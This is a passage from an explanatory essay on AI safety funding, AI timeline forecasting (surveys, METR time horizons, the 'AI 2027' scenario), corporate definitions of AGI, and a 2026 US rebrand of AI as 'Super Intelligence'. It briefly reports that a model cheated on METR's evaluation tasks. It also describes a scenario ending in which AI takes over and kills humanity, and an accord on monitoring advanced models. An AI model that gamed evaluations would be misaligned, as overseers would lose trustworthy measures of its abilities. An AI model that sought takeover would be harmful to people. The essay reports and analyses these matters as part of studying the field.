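It then assumes that these donors favour people who share their view of the danger. The evidence for this is mixed. In Project Tailwind, its call for founders of new AI safety organisations, Coefficient automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. The rule covers only a proposal's subject, so a sceptic could in principle propose a study showing that the risk is small. In practice, few people want to spend years working on a danger they think is imaginary.

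The field can select for people who worry about catastrophe even if funders are fair. Suppose 100 people take a course and 40 of them finish it worried about catastrophe. Half of the worried people apply for career grants, as do three of the other 60. Of the 23 applicants, 87% are worried, compared with 40% of the class. A funder who chose among them at random would still tend to create a workforce in which a large majority shared that worry. People already in the field may also keep quiet about their doubts, since a few organisations control the next grant or job.

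Finally, the argument assumes that outsiders mistake this agreement for independent expert opinion. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed notes that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI came from AI safety. Readers may mistake these people's views for the field's consensus. She also worries about philanthropists who pay for journalism fellows in major newsrooms, and told Hendrix that she had seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. Readers who don't know that two experts share a funder can't take that into account when judging how independent their views are.

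Defenders reply that the funders also pay for disagreement. In 2023 Open Philanthropy funded a project in which eleven people sceptical of AI risk spent eight weeks debating eleven who were worried about it. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, so the money didn't buy their agreement. But long-term funding still favours the worried side, because someone worried about AI risk can build a whole career on grants, while a sceptic who takes part in one project then goes back to other work.

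Defenders also point out that members of the community disagree about almost everything else. MIRI wants to shut down the development that Anthropic is carrying out, and donors support people close to both. This is good evidence that funders do not dictate policy, but weaker evidence that funding has not shaped belief in the danger itself. Both groups think AI could cause a catastrophe, and critics say the funding selects for that belief.

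The selection argument does not explain why people outside this system became worried. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had built their careers on university and company money long before they signed the statement on extinction. The argument also does not show that the community is wrong, because people who enter a field for the same reason can still be right. But a hundred researchers who came through the same courses and grants do not provide a hundred independent opinions, and the opinion of someone with nothing to gain from the field's growth is stronger evidence than that of one more researcher with the same background.

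## The organisations that forecast when powerful AI will arrive

An AI timeline is an estimate of when a given level of AI will arrive. A complete timeline defines an event and gives the probability that it will happen by each date. "AGI by 2030" is incomplete because it gives no probability and organisations define AGI differently. A median date alone can also mislead because it doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for expecting very fast progress, gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 10% chance of not arriving before 2195.

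Ray Kurzweil based his forecasts on the price of computing, and Ajeya Cotra based hers on comparisons with the brain. Others survey researchers, pool many people's guesses, extend measured trends or write detailed scenarios. Many forecasters depend on the same donors as the AI safety community.

### AI Impacts and its survey of researchers

AI Impacts, the forecasting project that Katja Grace helped start, runs the best-known survey of AI researchers. In October 2023 it emailed everyone it could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues the year before. It offered $50 for taking part and described the topic vaguely, so that the invitation wouldn't mainly attract people who worried about AI. Of the 18,459 researchers with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied.

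In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. These respondents' combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Other respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

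The two dates were 69 years apart, though they should have been close. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job, and both questions were about what was feasible, not what employers would adopt. The group asked about jobs had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, which may have brought the practical obstacles to mind. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason for the gap.

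The form of the question affected the forecasts even when the event was the same. Respondents who named a year for each given probability put a 50% chance of AI doing every task 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each given year put it 34 years away. The figure of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey in the series, which had 352 respondents. They gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at every task by 2061. That date moved only one year, to 2060, in the 2022 survey, then jumped to 2047 in 2023. Donors spent heavily on AI safety between 2016 and 2022, with almost no effect on the date. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the open letters of 2023 all came out between the last two surveys. The new systems are the likelier cause of the jump, because most respondents worked with the technology and few had thought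 much about superhuman machines.

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, according to the paper's 2025 journal version. Critics objected to both the funders and the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required people to assume machines would eventually outperform humans at everything. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face noted that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

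Grace answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that money for such work is easy to find, so her team has little reason to please any funder. That reply is weak because critics complain that donors with one view of AI make the money easy to find. Her evidence about who responded to the survey is stronger. Respondents who had thought little about the effects of superhuman machines gave the same median risk of extinction, 5%, as everyone else. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the others but were less likely to respond, so a more representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

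The survey's respondents thought it would take 27 years, until 2050, before AI had an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) notes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that OpenAI's AI solved one in 88 hours in the autumn of 2026. Specialists still disagreed widely in 2025. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts surveyed that year gave at least an 81% chance of AI solving such a problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

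AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The questions and samples differ, so this is only a rough sign that opinion has moved.

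### Pooled forecasts

Metaculus is a public forecasting website that Anthony Aguirre, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, helped to start in 2015. Open Philanthropy has been a major funder. Users give probabilities, and the site combines them and scores each user once the outcome is known. Metaculus's best-known question on AGI requires one system to hold a long conversation that expert judges can't tell from a person's, assemble a model car from instructions, and pass tests of knowledge and programming. An AI that could do all office work but couldn't assemble the car would fail. The users' median date for such a system moved from around the middle of the century at the start of 2022 to the early 2030s by the end of 2024, and some of the sharpest shifts towards earlier dates came within weeks of the release of new AI models.

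The Forecasting Research Institute chooses its forecasters more carefully. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who helped found it, had shown that many experts predict world events badly and that some amateurs, whom he called superforecasters, predict them well. Open Philanthropy funded the institute's 2023 debate between sceptics and worriers. The institute's regular panel now includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public.

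In the spring of 2026 the panel considered a demanding definition of AGI. It requires a system on sale to the public to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 from the experts and 2047 from the superforecasters.

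These dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On that assumption, the experts' probability was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Someone who held all their median views would reach an overall 50% chance in about 2057, when the conditional probability would be 62.5% (80% of 62.5% is 50%).

The pseudonymous blogger titotal found a similar problem in an earlier round. Experts had estimated that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that events best matched the rapid scenario, but the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. A forecaster who was certain that progress would be slow could still answer 23% if they expected some colleagues to misjudge it. The institute corrected its report after titotal explained the error.

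### Measured trends

Epoch AI, a research group founded in 2022 with Open Philanthropy as its main early funder, tracks the computing power that goes into AI models and how well they score on tests. It has estimated that the computing used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. Other forecasters use such figures in their own models to predict when powerful AI will arrive.

Epoch also had a damaging dispute over its funding from OpenAI. In November 2024 it published FrontierMath, a test of hundreds of new, very hard mathematics problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. Earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. Epoch said that its contract had prevented it from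 telling people sooner and that it should have negotiated harder. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

The public version of o3 solved about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it in April 2025, though OpenAI had tested a different version. Many people took OpenAI's December figure as a reason to expect AGI sooner, but readers had good reason to distrust it. The broader trend was still real, as AI has since solved open problems whose answers nobody could have leaked.

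METR, a non-profit funded by donations that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures the length of the tasks AI can finish. It times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, doubling every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis on a forum, argues that horizons now grow tenfold a year and that this suggests a median of three years to AGI.

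Forecasts depend heavily on which trend is used. In May 2026 METR found that Mythos, a model made by Anthropic, could do tasks that take people 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80% success. Reaching a month of full-time work, or about 167 hours, would require nearly six more doublings. That would take about three years and four months at the older pace, but 21 months if task length grew tenfold a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts had just predicted that the best model at the end of 2026 would do 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success, and Mythos almost reached that level with more than seven months to go.

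Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a software engineer, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. METR is also running out of hard tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it ignored them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

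For METR's most influential recent work, its researchers spent three months inside Anthropic. In November 2026 they estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was doing so much of the research.

### Scenarios and "AI 2027"

Unlike a forecast, which gives the probability of an event, a scenario tells one possible story in detail so readers can see how one event might lead to the next. Even a good scenario is unlikely to come true as written. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening. Yet readers often find more detailed stories more believable.

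Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a roughly 165-page series of essays, combines a forecast with a scenario. Aschenbrenner had worked for the FTX Future Fund and then on safety at OpenAI, which dismissed him that April. He estimated that training computation and the efficiency of algorithms were each growing about threefold a year, for a combined growth of roughly tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in four years. He argued that a jump of about that size had taken AI from the level of a preschool child in 2019 to that of a clever secondary school pupil in 2023, so another made AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". The school comparison is the weak point, because equal increases in computation need not produce equal increases in ability. He also urged the United States to stay ahead of China and to prepare a government project to build superintelligence.

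Aschenbrenner then started an investment fund with the same name. Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and by mid-2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion, the Wall Street Journal reported. The fund bets on companies that stand to gain from the growth of AI, which resembles Thiel's advice in 2007 to own part of whatever the singularity makes valuable. Aschenbrenner loses money if he is badly wrong, which is a reason to take his forecast seriously, but he also gains when other investors come to agree with him.

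Kokotajlo's non-profit, the AI Futures Project, published the scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025. Donations and grants fund the project, including $80,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to EA Crux Project's *AI Futures Project*. To write the scenario, the project extended trends in computing and AI ability, played through possible futures in about 25 tabletop exercises, and sought comments from about 100 people. In the scenario, a fictional company automates programming early in 2027, then AI research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year. In one ending the AI takes over and kills humanity, and in the other people slow AI development in time, but a small group ends up with enormous power. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read "AI 2027".

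Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already slipped to 2028 before *AI 2027* was published. His co-author Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that they kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". Kokotajlo has revised his dates several times since, and the milestones they refer to have also changed.

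| Time of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| About the end of 2025 | AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human programmers | Late 2029 |
| Early 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that a company would choose over the best team of human researchers | End of 2028 |
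| November 2026 | The same | 2027 |

The latest change, in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), rests mainly on METR's work at Anthropic. All the authors now think AI will probably surpass the best human research teams in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the doubled pace to AI. On a logarithmic scale, that is a speed-up of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which matches the authors' figure and puts events five months ahead of their story. But METR said it would not be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, which by the same calculation gives an AI speed-up of between 1.2 and 2.4. The five-month lead is therefore very uncertain.

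Less than three months earlier, the authors' most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November at under 4%. They don't yet know why it was wrong. "AI 2027" therefore did better on this measure than the mathematical model its authors built afterwards. The scenario also correctly predicted clumsy AI agents in 2025 and AI that noticeably sped up research in 2026.

A wider group of forecasters made predictions for 2025, which the AI Futures Project, Epoch AI and AI Digest later checked. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecasts were about right on AI test scores, too low on companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The forecasters mostly expected human-level AI early, with a median of 2030, so their accuracy on test scores gives some support to short timelines, though accuracy over a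 single year is weak evidence about a date five years away.

### Do short timelines fulfil themselves?

Some critics accuse these forecasters of hastening what they predict. The accusation applies Van Lente's account of promises to AI, and its first premise is that people with money or power believe short timelines. Aschenbrenner's investors and Vance's interest show that such people at least pay attention. In *‘I was seriously wrong’* (November 2026), Croxton also told readers of a defence news site that superintelligence might arrive the next year.

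It then assumes that belief leads to more investment. This happened with Aschenbrenner's fund, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues hold the same belief and want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Investors also have reasons to invest that don't depend on any scenario, since AI companies' revenue grew faster in 2025 than the forecasters expected.

The next premise is that more investment brings powerful AI sooner. AI Impacts asked researchers how much slower progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of each input. The researchers thought that funding, computing, data, effort and algorithms had all mattered. How much sooner powerful AI arrives depends partly on how much forecasts raise spending. If AI spending doubles every year and powerful AI arrives when yearly spending reaches a certain level, forecasts that raise spending by 5% bring the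 date forward by about 26 days, while forecasts that start a race and raise it by 50% bring the date forward by seven months.

Critics conclude that forecasters share the blame for any harm from building AI too fast, and shouldn't get full credit if their dates prove right. Forecasters can reply that keeping quiet would leave the subject to AI companies. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Governments also need some idea of the date to prepare.

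The charge is more convincing against Aschenbrenner, who urged a national effort and then raised money to invest in it, than against AI Impacts, whose forecast of 2047 gave investors little reason to hurry. Nobody has estimated how much of the spending would have happened without any of these forecasts.

### The range of views in November 2026

| Forecaster | Time of forecast | Event | 50% date |
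|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in AI Impacts' survey | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers in AI Impacts' survey | October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if that happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI surpasses the best human research teams | 2027 |
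| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) called himself "moderately bearish" in the short term. He argued that companies wouldn't need to train models on one skill after another if the models were close to learning as people do. By November 2026, he had publicly changed his mind and expected AI to match or exceed the best human experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

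His main reason was that AI had gone from struggling with school mathematics competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Patel concedes that AI still does little to invent new mathematical theories, but thinks this matters less in AI research, where a company can adopt any method that improves its models without understanding why it works. The argument is weaker for research that needs large and slow experiments, because checking a proof costs far less than training a new model.

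Patel also relied on METR's work at Anthropic and thanked Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote "AI 2027", for help with his essay, so his forecast and the AI Futures Project's are not independent evidence. Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy, gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year if nobody slows down, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

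Erdil, who used to work at Epoch and is now at Google DeepMind, is more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. They disagree mainly about whether better AI researchers could keep speeding up progress with a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil thinks the evidence that they could is too thin. Both still think the chance is high enough that governments need a plan.

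People inside the companies also expect faster progress than the public does. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff, but only 39% of American adults, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The staff see new systems first, but they chose to work at an AI company, and many own shares in it.

Events may soon settle part of the disagreement. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects that AI that year will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

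## How founders, companies and governments took up AGI and superintelligence

When Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010, few investors would consider a company whose goal was AGI. Since then, AI companies have written AGI into their contracts, and the US government has made "Super Intelligence" its official name for all AI. The companies and the government mean different things by these terms.

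### What the companies mean

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and others at Google DeepMind, replaces a single threshold for AGI with a scale. An AI counts as "competent" AGI if it does a wide range of non-physical tasks at least as well as the median skilled adult. If it outperforms everybody at them, it is a superintelligence. The scale measures what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it. The paper places ChatGPT at the lowest level of AGI, "emerging".

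OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition leaves open whether physical work counts. If it does, an AI that could do every office job but couldn't lay bricks or bathe a patient might fall short, though it would rank high on DeepMind's scale. OpenAI also promises in the charter that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing and help that rival.

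Microsoft, which first invested in OpenAI in 2019, had a financial interest in how AGI was defined. Its rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived, so an early declaration would benefit OpenAI at Microsoft's expense. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed to define AGI as systems that could earn the maximum profits to which OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if AGI came first. Their announcement didn't explain what test the panel would use.

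Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's investors in July 2025 that superintelligence, which he defined as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way, was now in sight, and he promised a "personal superintelligence" for everyone. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes a later warning from Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, that it is hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than humans in every field, a comparison for which there is no unit of measurement.

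Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, announced that its only goal and product would be a safe superintelligence. It did not define the term. By April 2025, investors valued the company at $32 billion, although it had no product for sale.

If OpenAI built a system that did bookkeeping, insurance claims and customer support for ten million firms, and made $2,000 a year in profit from each, it would earn $100 billion in five years and the system would count as AGI under the reported contract. The system would fail the charter's test, because those jobs are a small part of all valuable work, and DeepMind's, because three kinds of task are not a wide range. It would also fall far short of Meta's superintelligence. Conversely, if several companies, including OpenAI, built systems that outdid people at most valuable work, competition might push prices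 down so far that none of them could earn $100 billion. OpenAI's system would then be AGI under the charter but not under the contract.

### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

Legg believed in the goal long before he needed an investor. He has said that he began to expect human-level AI by about 2028 after reading one of Kurzweil's books in about 2001. His 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, is firmer evidence than this recollection because he finished it two years before DeepMind existed. Hagey also describes Yudkowsky as an inspiration to one of DeepMind's founders.

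Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the Singularity Summit in August 2010, and according to Hagey, Yudkowsky helped connect them with Peter Thiel. Hassabis has told interviewers that he met Thiel at a party at Thiel's house and talked about chess instead of pitching his company, hoping to be invited back. He was, and Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, became DeepMind's first major investor. Several participants give similar accounts and the dates fit, so this is strong testimony that the Summit led to the meeting. It doesn't show that the Summit changed anyone's expectations. Hassabis recalls spending about a year working out how to reach Thiel, and Thiel had already been funding Yudkowsky's institute since 2006.

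Without Thiel's money, DeepMind would probably have started a year or two later, or started on time with an investor who wanted a product first. The founders might have found the money elsewhere, since Hassabis had run a games company and published well-known research on memory, and other investors, including Elon Musk, joined later. After neural networks succeeded at image recognition in late 2012, big technology companies competed to hire people like DeepMind's, and Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. But the founders needed money in 2010, two years before that success, and Legg has said that they had to find someone crazy enough to fund an AGI company. It is possible that without Thiel they would have given up and taken university jobs.

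Jaan Tallinn has corrected some accounts that name him beside Thiel as a founding investor. His investment fund missed the first round, took part in the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company, which would have been worth about £4 million at the reported sale price.

### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Google's purchase of DeepMind alarmed Musk, who had invested in the company. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman emailed him that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Musk and Altman announced OpenAI that December with Greg Brockman, Sutskever and others.

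The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. It is better evidence than an interview because Altman wrote it before there was a company to defend, though he was also trying to interest Musk, a potential funder, in a project. By then both men had publicly recommended Bostrom's book.

The evidence for the other links comes from people's recollections. Hagey reports that Thiel's conversations with Altman about DeepMind's progress contributed to the idea for OpenAI, and that Thiel's complaints about technological stagnation had already interested Altman in ambitious engineering, including AI. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got him and many others interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted OpenAI shut down. He had no obvious reason to invent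 this influence, but he did not say what he would have done without Yudkowsky.

The claim that a conference run by a small charity led to ChatGPT is less certain than any of the links it depends on. Suppose there is a 50% chance that DeepMind needed the Summit to start when it did, a 50% chance that Altman and Musk would have worried less about Google without DeepMind, and a 70% chance that they would not have started OpenAI without that worry. The chance that OpenAI depended on the Summit is then about 18%. The second figure may be too high, because Google already had another strong AI laboratory, Google Brain.

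OpenAI's backers said they had committed $1 billion. In 2024 OpenAI disclosed that as a non-profit it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, including Open Philanthropy, which together make up roughly 14% of the $1 billion. The announced commitment still made it easier to hire researchers in 2015, because it led them to believe that OpenAI could afford to compete with Google.

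### Anthropic's first investors

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and started Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million that May. The other investors Anthropic named were James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and a Swiss non-profit, the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Manifund lists the Center, now called Macroscopic, as one of the main funders of AI safety. Four of the five named investors now also pay for AI safety research, directly or through organisations they fund.

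Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist, led the second round, which raised $580 million in April 2022. About $500 million of it came from FTX and its sister company, so his businesses supplied about 71% of the money raised across the two rounds. After FTX collapsed, its administrators sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay customers.

Anthropic's announcements name its investors, but it is unclear how much those investors' beliefs mattered. Tallinn and Moskovitz had supported AI safety for years, and the announcements named no ordinary venture firms. But Anthropic's founders had helped to build GPT-3, and venture investors were already backing AI laboratories with no connection to the safety community. Inflection, which Suleyman co-founded after leaving DeepMind, raised $225 million in 2022. Anthropic could probably have raised a similar amount from conventional investors.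 It is much less clear whether it could have raised $704 million from them before ChatGPT came out, and they might have asked for more control.

The donors who did most to spread the idea that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous also helped fund another competitor. Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that a safety-focused laboratory was good to have but was also a form of proliferation.

### Programmes that companies pay for

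AI companies also fund organisations that study or promote safe AI. Most of the 2026 figures below come from Manifund.

| Programme | Purpose | Who pays | Amount | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI (2016) | Guidance on responsible AI | Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft at first, later other members and charities | No sum announced at launch | A board of company and outside members |
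| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund (2023) | Grants for safety research | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists | Over $10 million | The Meridian Institute, then the companies' Forum |
| Google's Digital Futures Project (2023) | Policy research at think tanks and universities | Google's charitable arm | $20 million | Google's charitable arm |
| The Alignment Project | Research on making AI follow human intentions | The UK government, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and charities | Over £27 million | The UK's AI Security Institute |
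| OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme | Biological and cyber defence, model safety, effects on young people | The foundation, from its stake in OpenAI | Over $130 million in preparation by June 2026 | The foundation |
| Mercor AI Safety Fund (2026) | Grants to researchers in the US and UK | Mercor, a training-data company | $5 million | Mercor |
| Nvidia's UK pledge (2026) | Safety and security research on AI agents | Nvidia | Computing valued at $250 million over five years | Nvidia, through UK cloud companies |

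The Partnership on AI was supposed to bring companies and their critics together. The digital rights group Access Now left in 2020, saying it had not seen the partnership change how member companies behaved. Critics who join such a body get a hearing, and the companies can point to the critics' presence whether or not they take the advice.

The Meridian Institute, an independent body, originally ran the Frontier Model Forum's fund. The Forum, which the companies had set up, took over when the institute announced in 2025 that it was closing. The fund has named no new grantees in 2026 and appears to be winding down.

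The OpenAI Foundation is much richer. It has announced $815 million of commitments across all its programmes, which include curing diseases, and had paid out nearly $200 million by late September. Manifund found no published list of grants from the foundation's AI resilience programme and no way to apply for one. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs that programme, and when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Although the foundation formally controls the company, the same few people would have to decide whether to fund research that might slow OpenAI down and so reduce the foundation's own wealth.

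Nvidia's pledge will give researchers computing capacity rather than cash. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026), the capacity will come from cloud companies in Britain and average $50 million a year. Oxford, University College London and Imperial College are among the beneficiaries, but Nvidia had not yet decided how to divide it, Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026) noted. The gift could matter a great deal because safety researchers often can't afford to run experiments on large models. It also gets more laboratories used to Nvidia's chips, and gifts in kind usually cost the giver less than their stated value.

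Mercor's fund accepts applications from universities, non-profits and small start-ups, but not from start-ups that sell AI training data, which would compete with Mercor.

Companies also employ policy researchers directly. In 2026 Anthropic gathered several of its research teams into the Anthropic Institute, led by its co-founder Jack Clark. Such teams can study how customers use a product and what happens inside the laboratory, which outsiders rarely can. But the company decides what its researchers may publish. Wired reported in December 2025 that the economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI because he thought its economic research was turning into advocacy. OpenAI said it had widened the research.

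The Alignment Project partly solves the problem of relying on AI companies for money, because a government institute runs it and several funders share the cost. Other organisations refuse money from major AI companies altogether. One is the Astralis Foundation, a European funder of AI safety, which also takes nothing from those companies' employees.

### "Super Intelligence" at the White House

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order's stated reason was that today's systems do far more than imitate human intelligence. Trump later called people who kept using the old term "the enemy".

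The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Spam filters and programs that suggest films qualify, but a machine that set its own objectives might not. *What's In A Name?*, published by the law firm Arnold & Porter in November, explains that the order changes the terminology but not the legal definition. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to enact. Until Congress acts, the bookkeeping system imagined above would count as Super Intelligence under the order, although it would rank below competent AGI on DeepMind's scale.

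Agencies have adopted the term "Super Intelligence" unevenly. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) found that the government's AI.gov site used "AI" 45 times on 2 October and did not use "Super Intelligence". By 29 October the site had a new title and no longer used "AI". Giella found that the Energy Department was announcing awards for Super Intelligence in December, although half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their descriptions. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered the state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu said Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model close to, or past, "the high bar of super intelligence", which preserves the older meaning.

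The same day, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, Musk for xAI, and Brockman for OpenAI. They agreed to four layers of control over their most advanced models:

- Developers monitor each model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it might help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks.
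- An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
- An outside auditor checks it again.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Dario Amodei called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Reuters reported that the White House said in early December that the companies had agreed to have internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the month. These precautions are useful for current models, but someone who saw only the accord's title could think the companies had agreed on how to control machines far more intelligent than people. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) warned readers in *AISN #83*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that the term in the title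 meant AI in general.

The new usage makes it harder to discuss the old idea. In the week of Giella's article, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence, as the Future of Life Institute had the year before. Under the official definition, such a ban would cover spam filters. Surveys about when superintelligence will arrive will also be less reliable if some respondents think it already has. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey sees a practical problem for companies too, because their internal rules on AI have to match the terms that regulators use.

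The government's own website is inconsistent about whether superintelligence already exists. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* states that the country "is in a race for Super Intelligence", which implies that nobody has it yet, but also refers to the data centres that already "power" it. In *Intelligence(s) rebranded*, the linguist Thorne (2026) reprints an answer from ChatGPT that describes the effect well, saying that using the stronger word can make a prediction about the future "sound like a description of an existing reality".

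The term reached the highest level of government without most of its meaning, since the order's definition does not require a machine to be better than a person at anything. Trump defended the term by saying that "people are calling it that". He more likely picked it up from AI companies, which had put it in the names of laboratories and in letters to investors, than from Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

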